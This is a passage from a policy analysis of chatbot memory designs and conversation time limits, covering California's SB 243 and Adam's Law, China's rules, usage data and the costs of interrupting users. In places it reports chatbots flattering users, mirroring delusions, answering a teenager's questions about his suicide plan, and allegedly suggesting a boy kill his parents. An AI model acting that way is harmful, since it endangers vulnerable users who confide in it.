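Developers could also exclude sensitive topics from a chatbot's memory. In 2024, OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user asked. This seems difficult in practice. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had saved more than 95% of the memories studied without an explicit request, and had turned passing symptoms, such as a dry cough with an evening fever, into lasting facts about the user.

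Even if a rule against remembering health information worked perfectly, people would have to mention their ulcer or eating disorder again in every chat, and those who forgot would get advice meant for someone healthier. The rule would also miss many delusions, since a memory system might file a belief about a hidden code under hobbies or work rather than health.

Bensal and colleagues changed the notes to include the chatbot's side of the conversation, or to summarise the whole exchange instead of extracting the user's claims. Both changes reduced sycophancy substantially, and the chatbot remembered facts at least as well as before. Changing the notes gives up the least continuity of the options, although users might miss feeling that the chatbot had accepted their view. Nobody has tested this on people with delusions.

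Memories could also expire. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) proposes a system in which they fade at different rates depending on the category, and warns that wrongly keeping health or financial information could do real harm. Expiry works for a delusional theory that the user has stopped mentioning, but not for one they bring up every evening, because each mention renews the memory. The chatbot might also forget a permanent allergy that still matters.

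Separating memories by task would stop a theory from one set of chats from spreading to the rest. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends isolating sensitive memories in this way, and checking old or doubtful ones before they influence important actions. ChatGPT already offers something similar with project-only memory, which keeps a project's chats separate from all others. The drawback is that the chatbot can't connect information across projects, so it might plan a diet that is unsafe with a medicine the user mentioned in another project.

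Safety notes keep only the warnings, so the chatbot loses its familiarity with the rest of the user's life. They also reduce the user's privacy. OpenAI continues to use limited safety information in rare, high-risk situations even when a user has turned memory off. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) notes that people expect privacy when they disclose suicidal thoughts, but preventing suicide often requires sharing what they said. A user who fears that the chatbot will remember a disclosure in later chats may decide not to make it.

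## Chatbot time rules: from break reminders to California's one-hour limit

The first laws about long conversations with chatbots only required reminders, which users can ignore. From 1 July 2027, California will also limit children to an hour of companion chatbot use at a time and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings. There seems to be no published test of the reminders, and the main legislative analysis of the limits cites no study of time limits. The limits will probably reduce some children's use, but the law's wording leaves several easy ways around them.

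### Reminders every two or three hours

In August 2025, OpenAI added break reminders that appear during long ChatGPT sessions. Users can dismiss them and keep typing. A version for teenagers followed in July 2026.

A 2025 New York law, S-3008C, requires companion chatbots to tell users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243 followed later that year, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes it as the first such law with protections specifically for young people. Since January 2026, the California law has required that users the company knows are minors be reminded at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. An earlier draft, which the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in 2025, would have covered users of all ages, but its notice did not mention breaks.

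China's rules for "human-like" AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, set a shorter interval, requiring a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use, either in the conversation or in a pop-up. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this among the measures for users who show signs of dependence. But in the full text, translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa in *Interim Measures for Human-Like AI Interaction Services* (2026), the reminder applies to everyone who uses such a service for that long.

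The Chinese rules cover only services that offer ongoing emotional interaction, so they exempt work assistants and educational tools. Providers must give users an easy way to leave and may not try to keep the conversation going when a user asks to stop. They must also offer a special mode for minors with optional time limits, and they may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

| Rule | Who it covers | When it applies | Can the user continue? |
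|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S-3008C | All users of companion chatbots | At least every three hours | Yes |
| California, SB 243 | Users the company knows are minors | At least every three hours | Yes |
| China's 2026 rules | All users of emotionally interactive services | Every two hours of continuous use | Yes |
| California, SB 1119 (from July 2027) | Children, and everyone on services that do not check ages | After one hour at a time or two hours in a day | Not until the limit resets, unless a parent has changed it |

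Few people would see a three-hour reminder, since even on Character.AI the average user spent no more than about two hours a day. Someone who chatted for seven hours without stopping would see two reminders, the first after three hours.

### Whether reminders help or hurt

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, told California legislators in 2026 that there was "no empirical record" on whether SB 243 was working. It was opposing further regulation, but it was right about the evidence. The closest comparison is TikTok's prompt for teenagers, which barely reduced their use.

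Users may also already know what a reminder that the chatbot is not human would tell them. *Companion chatbots* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that became SB 1119, quotes research by Fraser and colleagues. They write that users often know, when they stop to think, that a companion chatbot is not a person, and still find the interaction meaningful. If so, repeating the fact every three hours is unlikely to weaken their attachment.

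Some critics go further and argue that the notice can hurt people in distress. Someone may confide in a chatbot late at night because they feel that nobody else would listen. A message that no human is there confirms that feeling without offering them anyone else to talk to. The argument is plausible, but neither it nor the case for the notices has been tested directly.

China's two-hour reminder mentions only the time, but when a provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must also display a prominent message that the replies come from an AI. If the critics are right, this message goes to the wrong people, because dependent users are the most likely to find it painful. California's SB 243 puts the suggestion to take a break and the statement about AI in the same notice, so even a careful study of that notice could not separate their effects. A company could do so by randomly showing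 some users only the suggestion and others only the statement.

California legislators also considered a forced pause. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes AB 1988, a bill that would apply when a user makes a statement that reasonably indicates intent to harm themselves or someone else. The chatbot would first encourage the user to seek immediate human support. If the user repeated or escalated the statement, the chatbot would have to pause for 20 minutes.

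This measure resembles means restriction more closely than the others do, because it tries to create a delay during the dangerous period. It also would not affect ordinary users. But unlike a simple time limit, it depends on recognising a crisis from the user's words. Twenty minutes is also short for a crisis that can last hours, and the user could open another chatbot in the meantime.

### What Adam's Law requires

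Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old ChatGPT user who died in April 2025. It sets four defaults for users under 18:

- at most one hour in a single continuous session with a companion chatbot
- at most two hours a day across all the companion chatbots that one company controls
- no persistent memory, with an exception for 16- and 17-year-olds
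- no push notifications

Only a parent can change these settings, through an account linked to the child's. Among other things, the law also bans chatbots from expressing romantic interest in children, flattering them excessively, discouraging them from taking breaks, or encouraging them to get round parental controls. The Assembly committee describes a lawsuit relevant to the last of these bans, in which a Texas family alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had suggested to their son that killing his parents would be a justified response to limits on his screen time.

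General-purpose chatbots probably count as companion chatbots under the law. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how the company markets it. A chatbot that can recall past interactions and meet a user's social needs when asked may qualify. The Assembly committee names ChatGPT and Gemini as chatbots that can be companions.

Companies must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. From 2027, phones and computers will send apps an age bracket that the owner entered when setting up the device. Without this signal, as in many web browsers, the company has to use a method such as face analysis or an identity document. The regulations that California's attorney general proposed in May 2026 would not allow companies to rely only on asking users for their age.

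A company that chooses not to check ages may lift the time limits only for people it actually knows are not children. An adult on such a service could therefore run out of time after two hours and have no parent to change the setting.

Companies can also exclude children altogether, in which case they only have to check ages and publish how they do it. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, because he feared it would lead to a total ban on minors' use. Adam's Law does not require a ban, but some companies may decide that excluding children is cheaper than building parental controls and assessing risks to them.

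Companies have a strong financial reason to comply. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A company that negligently failed to apply the limits to 10,000 children could owe up to $50 million. The largest fine specific to the Chinese rules is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators there can also order a company to stop offering the service.

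For the first six months of 2027, California may require neither the old reminder nor the new limits. According to Eichen and Leong, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeals SB 243's three-hour reminder for minors. The new duties start only on 1 July, and the text that GovBuddy reproduces gives no later date for the repeal.

### Memory and the exception for older teenagers

A June 2026 draft would have made companies delete children's conversations within 48 hours by default. The final version lets companies keep the conversations as long as the chatbot does not draw on them in new ones. The law's definition of persistent memory excludes information necessary for the child's safety, so OpenAI could presumably keep using its safety notes.

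The law is less clear about whether children under 16 can reopen an earlier conversation. It explicitly allows 16- and 17-year-olds to do so, provided that the company does not use the stored conversations to build a lasting profile of them, but it contains no such permission for younger children. Legislators may have meant that under-16s must start a new conversation each time. Or they may have thought that continuing an old chat obviously did not count as memory, and added the permission for older teenagers only to be safe.

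The answer strongly affects long-conversation drift. If under-16s can reopen the same conversation every day, its context keeps growing despite the time limits. If they can't, the law clears the context far more thoroughly than the time limits alone would.

The exception for 16- and 17-year-olds also lets companies switch persistent memory on by default, if they have effective guardrails against the risk that memory will weaken their safety measures. The law gives two examples of suitable controls. One is to stop the chatbot from using its memory to reinforce, recall or extend earlier conversations on topics that the company considers high-risk. The other is "research-backed technical controls, including limits on multiturn conversations". The law does not require a turn limit or suggest a number of turns.

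A turn limit works poorly here because persistent memory restores some of what the restart clears. If the results of Bensal and colleagues apply to this case, a company relying only on a turn limit might delete the conversation but keep the more harmful memory notes.

Blocking memories of risky topics addresses the problem more directly, but like a rule against remembering health details, it could miss many delusions.

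It will also be hard to say which limits are "research-backed". The experiments on clearing the context don't show whether a limit of 20, 50 or 200 turns would protect a teenager, and the answer probably varies between models.

### How the time limits would work in practice

The June draft limited a child to one hour in a "single conversation", while the final law refers to a "single continuous usage session". Under the draft, a child might have been able to start a new conversation after an hour and carry on, as Bing's users did when they reached the turn limit. The new wording prevents that, but reaching the limit no longer has to clear the context.

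The law does not define a continuous session, so it is unclear how long a child has to stop before the hour starts again. If five minutes is enough, a child could use the full two-hour daily allowance in two hours and five minutes, and the one-hour limit would hardly matter. If the break had to last an hour, the same two hours of chat would take three hours. The Norwegian gambling trial suggests that the length of the break could affect behaviour, since 15-minute pauses kept players away for longer than shorter pauses did.

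The text also does not specify when a day begins or restrict use at night. If the daily allowance resets at midnight and five-minute breaks are enough, a child could start at 9:55 p.m. and chat for four hours by 2:10 a.m. without breaking either limit. A child losing sleep to a chatbot is one of the clearest cases for a time limit, but on this reading the law would do little for them that night. A company could avoid the problem by resetting the allowance at, say, 6 a.m.

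The hourly limit applies to a session with "a companion chatbot", while the daily limit covers all of a company's chatbots together. If each character on a service counts as a separate chatbot, a child might be able to restart the hour by switching characters, without taking the five-minute break. A court or regulator could well reject that reading, because it would make the hourly limit almost meaningless on services with many characters.

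Switching to another company's chatbot is the simplest way around the daily limit, and it is clearly legal. A teenager could use ChatGPT for two hours, then Gemini for two, then a companion app for two more. Parents who want a two-hour total would have to set that limit on the phone itself or divide the time between apps. The law has the same weakness as Sweden's deposit cap, which applied separately to each gambling company.

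Some children will have no way to extend the limit. If no parent has linked an account, the company is not allowed to change the defaults, even for a 17-year-old whose parents would agree to it. Emancipated minors, who are legally independent of their parents, may have nobody who can change the settings until they turn 18, because the law does not count their parents as parents for this purpose.

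Schoolwork counts towards the limit if the student uses a companion chatbot for it. The law exempts colleges that provide a chatbot only for educational use, but it has no exemption for high schools or homework. A student who spends 90 minutes on an essay with ChatGPT would have half an hour left that day for mathematics. The law would not cover a tutoring program that could not meet social needs, and a parent could raise the limit before exams. China's exemption for educational services avoids the problem, but it may be hard to apply when a student uses a general chatbot for help with an essay and then starts confiding in it.

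The time limits also contain no explicit exception for a child in crisis. The law requires companies to refer children to crisis services and, if there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, to notify a parent or offer a direct connection to a crisis line. But it doesn't specify what happens if the hour runs out during these steps.

### The evidence legislators cited

The Assembly committee's analysis gives plenty of evidence that chatbots can harm young people, but little evidence about time limits. It lists four suicides of teenagers and young adults that families or lawyers have linked to chatbots. In one case, a 23-year-old in Texas allegedly had a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT before his death in July 2025. A one-hour limit would have interrupted that conversation, but Adam's Law would not have applied because he was an adult.

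The committee quotes from Raine's last exchange with ChatGPT, in which the chatbot answered practical questions about how he planned to die. A time limit does not prevent such a reply if the child still has time left that day. The law's crisis protocol and its duty to prevent replies that encourage self-harm are more relevant to his death than the limits, although fewer hours of chat over the preceding months might have given other people more chance to notice.

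The committee also relies on a 2026 *Science* study of sycophancy by Cheng and colleagues. It found that AI models endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did, and that a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to repair a conflict. These findings support the law's restrictions on flattery, but limiting children to two hours a day will not prevent the harm if one conversation is enough to cause it.

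Dohnány and colleagues proposed a feedback loop in which harm builds up as a conversation continues, which would better support time limits. In its discussion of psychosis, the committee cites their work, a psychiatrist who had treated 15 patients, and an estimate, based on OpenAI's data, that 560,000 weekly users may show signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure shows whether the people affected would have done better with shorter sessions.

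The most direct support comes from a report by Minnesota's attorney general, which describes overuse and addiction as primary risks of personalised chatbots. It also says that about half of teenagers have used companion chatbots, 24% use them at least weekly and 11% use them daily. The two-hour limit would mostly affect the heavier daily users, although teenagers who use general chatbots for other purposes could reach it too.

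The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026) describes the bill as a response to the risk of "prolonged chatbot interactions by children". It quotes OpenAI's 2024 concern that extended interaction might reduce some users' need for human contact. OpenAI presented this as a question for further study and noted that the effect might benefit lonely people.

The Assembly committee does not explain why the limits are one hour and two hours. The numbers are reasonable guesses, but the evidence would fit 45 minutes or three hours equally well.

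### Support and objections

The bill passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children* from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI also supported the bill and praised it for combining protection with "continued access to useful AI tools".

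Earlier in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children, then put it on hold after child-safety groups and others objected to its contents and to the process. The Assembly committee writes that the bill built on that measure's framework. OpenAI's support for the bill shows that a leading company considers the limits acceptable. It is much weaker evidence that the limits will protect children, since a company may prefer a rule it can easily follow to a stricter one.

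TechNet objected that fixed limits make little sense for such a wide range of products. The bill already required companies to assess each chatbot's risks, and TechNet argued that this assessment should determine the safeguards. The same two-hour limit applies to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork and a 13-year-old with a romantic companion, although their situations are very different. But TechNet's alternative would let each company judge the risks of its own product, and companies earn money from the use that a limit would cut.

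In April, the Children's Advocacy Institute opposed the bill because it did not stop companies from emotionally manipulating children into coming back. The final law partly meets this objection by barring chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support and from claiming a special relationship with the child. Another group, Oakland Privacy, wanted the protections to cover adults as well.

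The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, opposes legal time limits in general. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the foundation, Ambrose (2026) advises lawmakers not to regulate time limits. But Ambrose wants companies to offer time limits as a parental control, and approves of the part of the CHATBOT Act, a federal bill from April 2026, that would let parents set them.

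Parents can choose the limit under either approach, so the disagreement is about what happens when they do nothing. Adam's Law then limits the child to two hours a day, while the approach Ambrose prefers sets no limit. Companies had already begun to offer parental controls. According to the Assembly committee, Meta introduced daily time limits that parents can set for its chatbots, and OpenAI announced that parents could switch off ChatGPT's memory.

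Very few gamblers set a limit for themselves, which suggests that the default will matter a great deal for chatbots too. Parents may be more careful with their children than gamblers are with themselves, but many will never open the settings. A default limit protects children whose parents don't know about the risk. It also restricts children who use chatbots harmlessly and whose parents are just as unlikely to change the default.

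Another proposal before Congress, the Addictive Design Act, includes a two-hour threshold. California's daily limit is also two hours, but the match is not additional evidence for that number.

Companies may also challenge the limits in court. The Senate Judiciary Committee considered whether the bill's notices and advertising rules were compatible with the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but did not address the time limits in that discussion. The Assembly committee's staff argued that the state violates no one's rights by stopping an AI that is operating on its own. They acknowledged that children have a right to information, and that courts have not settled whether this right covers machine-generated text.

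### What could show whether the law works

Figures from a single company would be misleading. If ChatGPT's records showed that children's use had fallen by a third after July 2027, the children might have spent that time sleeping or using another chatbot. Researchers need to measure use across all services, for instance by asking a group of families to share screen-time records from their children's phones and computers. They should also measure what the limits are supposed to improve, especially sleep and time with other people.

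Comparing California with other states would help separate the law's effect from general trends. Suppose, with invented figures, that 16-year-olds' average daily chatbot use across all services fell from 70 minutes to 62 in California but rose from 70 to 74 in Nevada. The law's estimated effect would be a reduction of 12 minutes, assuming use in California would otherwise have risen by four minutes, as it did in Nevada. If companies find it simpler to apply the new settings nationwide, however, there will be no unaffected state to compare with.

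Companies could also compare users before and after certain birthdays. The time limits end at 18, and the comparison would show how much use rises in the following weeks. At 16, the time limits stay the same but a company may switch on persistent memory. If signs of delusion or dependence increased soon after that birthday, memory would be a likely cause. This comparison would be especially useful because the law otherwise changes many things at once. If children are better off in 2028, the improvement could come from the time limits, the ban on flattery, the crisis protocol or better models.

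From July 2027, California's SB 243 requires companies to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. The first reports should cover a period before the limits, and later reports should cover the period after them. But a fall in referrals would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that fewer children were in crisis, that they spent less time chatting, or that they were in crisis on another service. The new crisis protocol may also change how readily chatbots make referrals.

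Large companies must complete their first independent audit by January 2029, while those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Auditors must document any testing of whether a company's safeguards work, but the public will see only a high-level summary. The June draft would have given qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data, but legislators removed that provision from the final law. Chinese providers must also assess how long people use their services and how old those people are, but they submit these assessments to regulators and need not publish them.

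A randomised trial would give the best evidence, and one would be fairly easy to run because the law doesn't define a continuous session. A company could randomly assign children to breaks of 5, 15 or 60 minutes before the next hour begins. It could also compare the one-hour limit with a 30-minute limit. No child would have more time than the law allows. With parents' consent, researchers could then track the children's sleep and use of other chatbots to find out whether a longer break leads them to stop for the night or just to open a different app.

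## What limits cost ordinary users and people in distress

Few chatbot conversations are long enough for a typical limit to interrupt them. The ones that are long enough include programming, study, fiction and emotional support as well as delusional spirals, so a limit that stops one person at risk may also stop dozens who are not. That can still be worthwhile if each interruption does little harm. But interruptions could do a lot of harm to people doing long pieces of work, and to people in distress who have nobody else to talk to.

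### Who has long conversations

Chatbot companies mostly publish totals and percentages, which outside researchers cannot re-analyse (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2026). The best figures on conversation length therefore come from other collections. WildChat is a free chatbot whose users agree to let researchers see their chats. *ShareChat* (2025) contains 142,808 conversations that people had shared publicly, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) gives separate figures for four of the five chatbots in that collection. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the ChatGPT histories of 300 regular users.

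| Conversations | Average turns | Median turns |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 4.7 million conversations | 1.7 | 1 or 2, depending on the study |
| ShareChat, all chatbots | 4.6 | 2 |
| ShareChat, ChatGPT only | 7.5 | 3 |
| ShareChat, Gemini only | 11.2 | 3 |
| Histories from Karnam and colleagues | 6.0 | Not given |

Half of the shared Gemini conversations ended within three turns, but the average length was almost four times that, so a small number must have been very long. Microsoft saw a similar pattern with Bing, where about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

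None of these collections is typical. People may share their more interesting conversations, and Karnam and colleagues accepted only people with at least 100 conversations, so both sources probably overstate the usual length. WildChat probably understates it, since nearly 95% of its users had only one conversation.

The average conversation in the donated histories lasted 16.6 hours, presumably because people came back to old conversations. A turn limit would eventually end a conversation like that, but a session limit might never affect it.

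Conversation length also depends on the subject. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that tutoring and health conversations were the longest in WildChat's Australian data, at 3.1 turns on average, followed by relationships and personal reflection at 3.0. Translation took 1.4 turns. These averages are all far below any limit a company is likely to set, but they suggest that learning and personal advice need more back-and-forth than simple requests. The customer service chats that *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) examined were also short, with a median of three turns and only about one in twenty reaching ten.

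Heavy users of consumer chatbots use them for more than work. In the 2025 trial by MIT and OpenAI, small talk grew most as a share of conversations with heavier use (*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, 2025). Karnam and colleagues classified 14% of turns as companionship, of which 43% were role-play and 24% were about mental health. Companionship conversations used to be shorter than those in which people wanted advice or help with a task, but by mid-2025 they were about as long.

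Personal use is common. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that it made up 55% to 64% of ChatGPT conversations in each of the four countries they studied, and that the share of conversations in which people expressed themselves had grown from a few percent to about a fifth or more. OpenAI's data show that the work-related share of messages on consumer accounts fell steadily from July 2024 to December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026).

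Emotional conversations are a small part of the total. The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports that 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations concerned relationships and personal reflection. Tutoring alone accounted for roughly 10% of messages in June 2025, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of Claude conversations as emotional or personal. In conversations with at least 50 user messages, Anthropic found people working through trauma and conflicts at work, but also collaborating on creative projects and discussing whether AI is conscious. It did not publish how common each use was, which would be the most useful figure for setting a turn limit.

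### What a limit would interrupt in agent work

Figures for consumer chatbots leave out much of the longest use. The data in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), for example, exclude Codex, an agent that writes and runs code with little supervision, and OpenAI's products for companies and schools. Anthropic reports that people who use Claude Code, a similar agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. That is four hours every working day, twice the daily limit California has chosen for children.

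Turn limits work poorly for agentic coding because one message can start a long job. The median turn in Claude Code took about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026 (The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). Twenty 45-minute turns would take 15 hours and stay within a 20-turn limit, while a student with 25 quick chemistry questions would exceed it within an hour.

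If a one-hour time limit counts the time the model spends working, it could cut off a long job that the user isn't watching. Counting only the time a person spends reading and typing would avoid this. It would also fit the limit's purpose better, because a background job takes no time away from sleep or friends.

Restarting a conversation with a coding agent would often erase the reasons for earlier decisions and the record of which approaches failed, so the agent may try those approaches again. A summary would preserve some of this information, and finished code would remain because it is stored in files.

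Companies and lawmakers could exempt work use from these limits, as China's reminder rule does for work assistants. The exemption is simple to apply to a separate programming tool. But a person may use a general chatbot to debug a program and then, later that night, to discuss a conspiracy, so a person or a program would have to read the conversation to know whether the exemption applied.

### How many of the people stopped are at risk

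OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap somewhat. No newer figures seem to be available. OpenAI warns that the numbers may change materially as its methods improve, and that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases.

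These estimates make it possible to work out roughly whom a limit would stop. Take a million users in one week, of whom 700 (0.07%) show signs of psychosis or mania. Assume that 1% of all users reach the limit, and that half of the 700 do. There are no data behind either assumption. The share of those stopped who belong to the target group is then:

**0.07% × 50% ÷ 1% = 3.5%**

The limit stops 10,000 people, but only 350 of them are in the target group, so it stops about 28 people outside that group for each person it is meant for. It also misses the other 350 people in the target group. Still, it reaches 50 times as many people in the target group as stopping 10,000 people at random, which would reach only seven.

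| Assumptions | People stopped | In the target group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10,000 | 350 | 3.5% |
| Stricter limit, reached by 10% of users and 80% of the target group | 100,000 | 560 | 0.56% |
| Looser limit, reached by 0.1% of users and 20% of the target group | 1,000 | 140 | 14% |
| Half of OpenAI's 0.07% are false positives | 10,000 | 175 | 1.75% |
| People with psychosis or mania chat no longer than anyone else | 10,000 | 7 | 0.07% |
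| Target group includes all three of OpenAI's categories | 10,000 | 1,850 | 18.5% |

The last row is too optimistic because it assumes that nobody belongs to more than one category. If the categories overlapped completely, the share would be 7.5%. The row also assumes that half of suicidal users reach the limit, although someone can mention suicide in a very short conversation.

The most important unknown is how much longer people with psychosis or mania chat than everyone else. OpenAI could find out from its own records by comparing the conversation lengths and daily hours of the users it flags with those of other users. Without that comparison, a company has to guess whether to set a limit of 50 turns or 200.

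A limit can be worthwhile even if it helps only a small share of the people it interrupts, just as a bridge barrier stands in front of thousands of people for every one it saves. Its value depends on how much each interruption burdens users and how many people the limit helps.

Suppose that being stopped helps one in ten of the 350, or 35 people. If each of the others loses ten minutes, the total is about 1,600 hours, or 46 hours for each person helped. That seems reasonable for preventing a psychotic episode. If each of them loses three hours of work, the figure rises to about 830 hours per person helped, and a narrower measure starts to look much better. The trade-off would be worse still if the limit only postponed the episode by a day.

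### What people gain from long use

Some users would lose support as well as time. A few studies suggest that this support helps people, but most of those studies involved fairly short chats.

The best evidence comes from a chatbot designed for treatment. In a 2025 trial, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group. However, a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because people on it know they are getting nothing. Staff also monitored the Therabot conversations, which does not happen with ordinary chatbots. Participants used Therabot for around six hours in total, so a two-hour daily limit would hardly have affected them.

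The evidence on loneliness is mixed, and chatbots may relieve it only briefly. De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that chatting with a companion chatbot momentarily reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person did. But the three-week Replika trial found no overall effect on loneliness, and ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely.

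In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked 102 people with experience of companion apps to chat with a role-play character for about ten minutes a day for a week, then stop for a week. Participants' mood tended to rise during each day's chat. Depression scores fell over the first week in two of the more distressed groups, which had 23 and 10 members. In the group of ten, the scores rose again after the chats stopped.

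Deng and colleagues interpret this rise as short-term relief that masks later deterioration. It could equally mean that the chats were helping and that people missed them. The study had no comparison group of people who never chatted, so the rise could also be ordinary fluctuation. It may not be real, either. The researchers report it as statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), but their test statistic (*Z* = 1.05) would normally correspond to a *p*-value of about 0.29.

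Their interviews with 16 other users give a better idea of what people value. One said a character helped with anxiety partly by going back through their history and reconnecting them with a calmer time. A memory limit would prevent that. Another felt relieved during chats, but then felt bad when they realised they would rather talk to the character than to people.

Anthropic's study of Claude is much larger but measures less. In conversations about personal matters with at least six user messages, users' language became slightly more positive between their first three messages and their last three. The study's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) shows that most changes were close to zero and that large changes in either direction were uncommon. This is evidence against the idea that emotional conversations usually become more negative as they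 go on.

It is weak evidence of benefit, though. People tend to describe a problem first and discuss solutions later, which would make their language more positive even if they felt no better. A person in a manic episode might also sound increasingly cheerful. Anthropic did not examine delusions or extreme use, and its sample contained little more than one conversation per user, so the results are of little use for understanding the heavy users whom limits would affect most.

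Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo, who study AI and mental health at the research institute Data & Society, write in Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users' Mental Health* that people turn to chatbots when they are lonely late at night or their anxiety spikes. At 2 a.m., a merely adequate reply may be one of their few options. Singh and Garofalo criticize chatbot companies, which makes this concession more persuasive, but they do not show that the replies help.

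### Whether an abrupt ending can harm someone in crisis

Morrin argues that cutting a person off may itself do harm. Morrin mainly objects to hard refusals, where a chatbot stops engaging as soon as a subject such as suicide comes up, and compares them to a psychotherapist leaving the room when the conversation becomes difficult.

The evidence comes from therapy and crisis lines. Morrin cites research that found poorer outcomes after imposed endings, and research in which patients who repaired a strained relationship with their therapist tended to do better. Callers to crisis lines often improve during the call, and if the connection is lost, they can also miss the follow-up.

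Morrin accepts that it is uncertain how well this applies to chatbots. Patients may drop out of therapy because it isn't working or because they are getting worse, so dropping out may not be what harms them. A trained crisis worker also steers the caller towards safety, whereas a chatbot in a delusional spiral may steer the user away from it, so ending that conversation could help the user.

A time limit also differs from a refusal. Therapy sessions usually end on schedule, and patients can accept this because they know when the session will end and when the next one is. A chatbot limit could work the same way if the user saw it coming. An ending triggered by a disclosure most resembles Morrin's therapist, because the person may conclude that they were too much even for a machine. A time limit that happens to expire a minute after the disclosure could feel just as bad.

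Companies could reduce this risk by warning users ten minutes ahead and by letting a crisis conversation continue until the chatbot has connected the person with someone else. But users might learn that mentioning suicide gets them more time. Morrin proposes supervised experiments that compare different ways of ending conversations and track what happens to people afterward. These would be worth running before a company or legislature settles on a rule for people in crisis.

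### Alternatives that affect fewer people

Narrower measures are meant to reach the same people with fewer interruptions. The table applies several of them, again with invented detection rates, to the same million users, 700 of whom show signs of psychosis or mania.

| Measure | Target group reached | Others affected | Target group's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal limit, as in the starting example | 350 | 9,650 | 3.5% |
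| Detection of risk signs, 80% caught, 1% false alarms | 560 | 9,993 | 5.3% |
| Detection of risk signs, 80% caught, 0.1% false alarms | 560 | 999 | 36% |
| Limit that applies only if the detector also finds risk signs (1% false alarms) | 280 | 97 | 74% |
| Hidden reminder to the model at the same length as the limit | 350 | 9,650 | 3.5% |
| Limit that users set themselves, chosen by 1.31% | 9 | 13,091 | 0.07% |

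A detector that wrongly flags 1% of healthy users produces nearly 10,000 false alarms because healthy users are so numerous. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing its task to testing for a rare disease. A detector needs a false-alarm rate well below 1% to be clearly better than the universal limit.

Limiting only long conversations that also show signs of risk works better than using either measure alone, and it spares nearly all the programmers and students. The 74% in the table assumes that false alarms are as rare among people who reach the limit as among everyone else. They would probably be more common, since a long conversation gives the detector more chances to make a mistake. The combination also reaches only 280 of the 700 people, fewer than either measure alone.

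Detection fails if people show no signs, or show signs that the software misses. Looking for users with a known diagnosis would miss even more. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports that 61% of AI psychosis cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis, many of whom would have had no earlier diagnosis to disclose. A universal limit has an advantage here because it applies even when no one has noticed the illness.

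What a chatbot does after detecting risk matters as much as how accurately it detects it. Singh and Garofalo want the chatbot to stop mirroring delusions and connect the user with a crisis line, a clinic or a professional. A false alarm would then give a healthy user a phone number they didn't want. If the alarm locked the account, the same mistake would do much more harm, and people might start hiding their symptoms. Even clinicians don't always agree on the right reply. Those who rated chatbot replies for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

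Limits that users set themselves restrict nobody against their will, so they place little burden on the 13,091 others in the table. But few people choose them. The 1.31% comes from the study of gamblers who could set a limit in advance. Even if people at risk were ten times as likely as others to set a limit, only about 92 of the 700 would do so. Someone convinced they have made a great discovery is also unlikely to think they need a limit, though a person who wants more sleep might.

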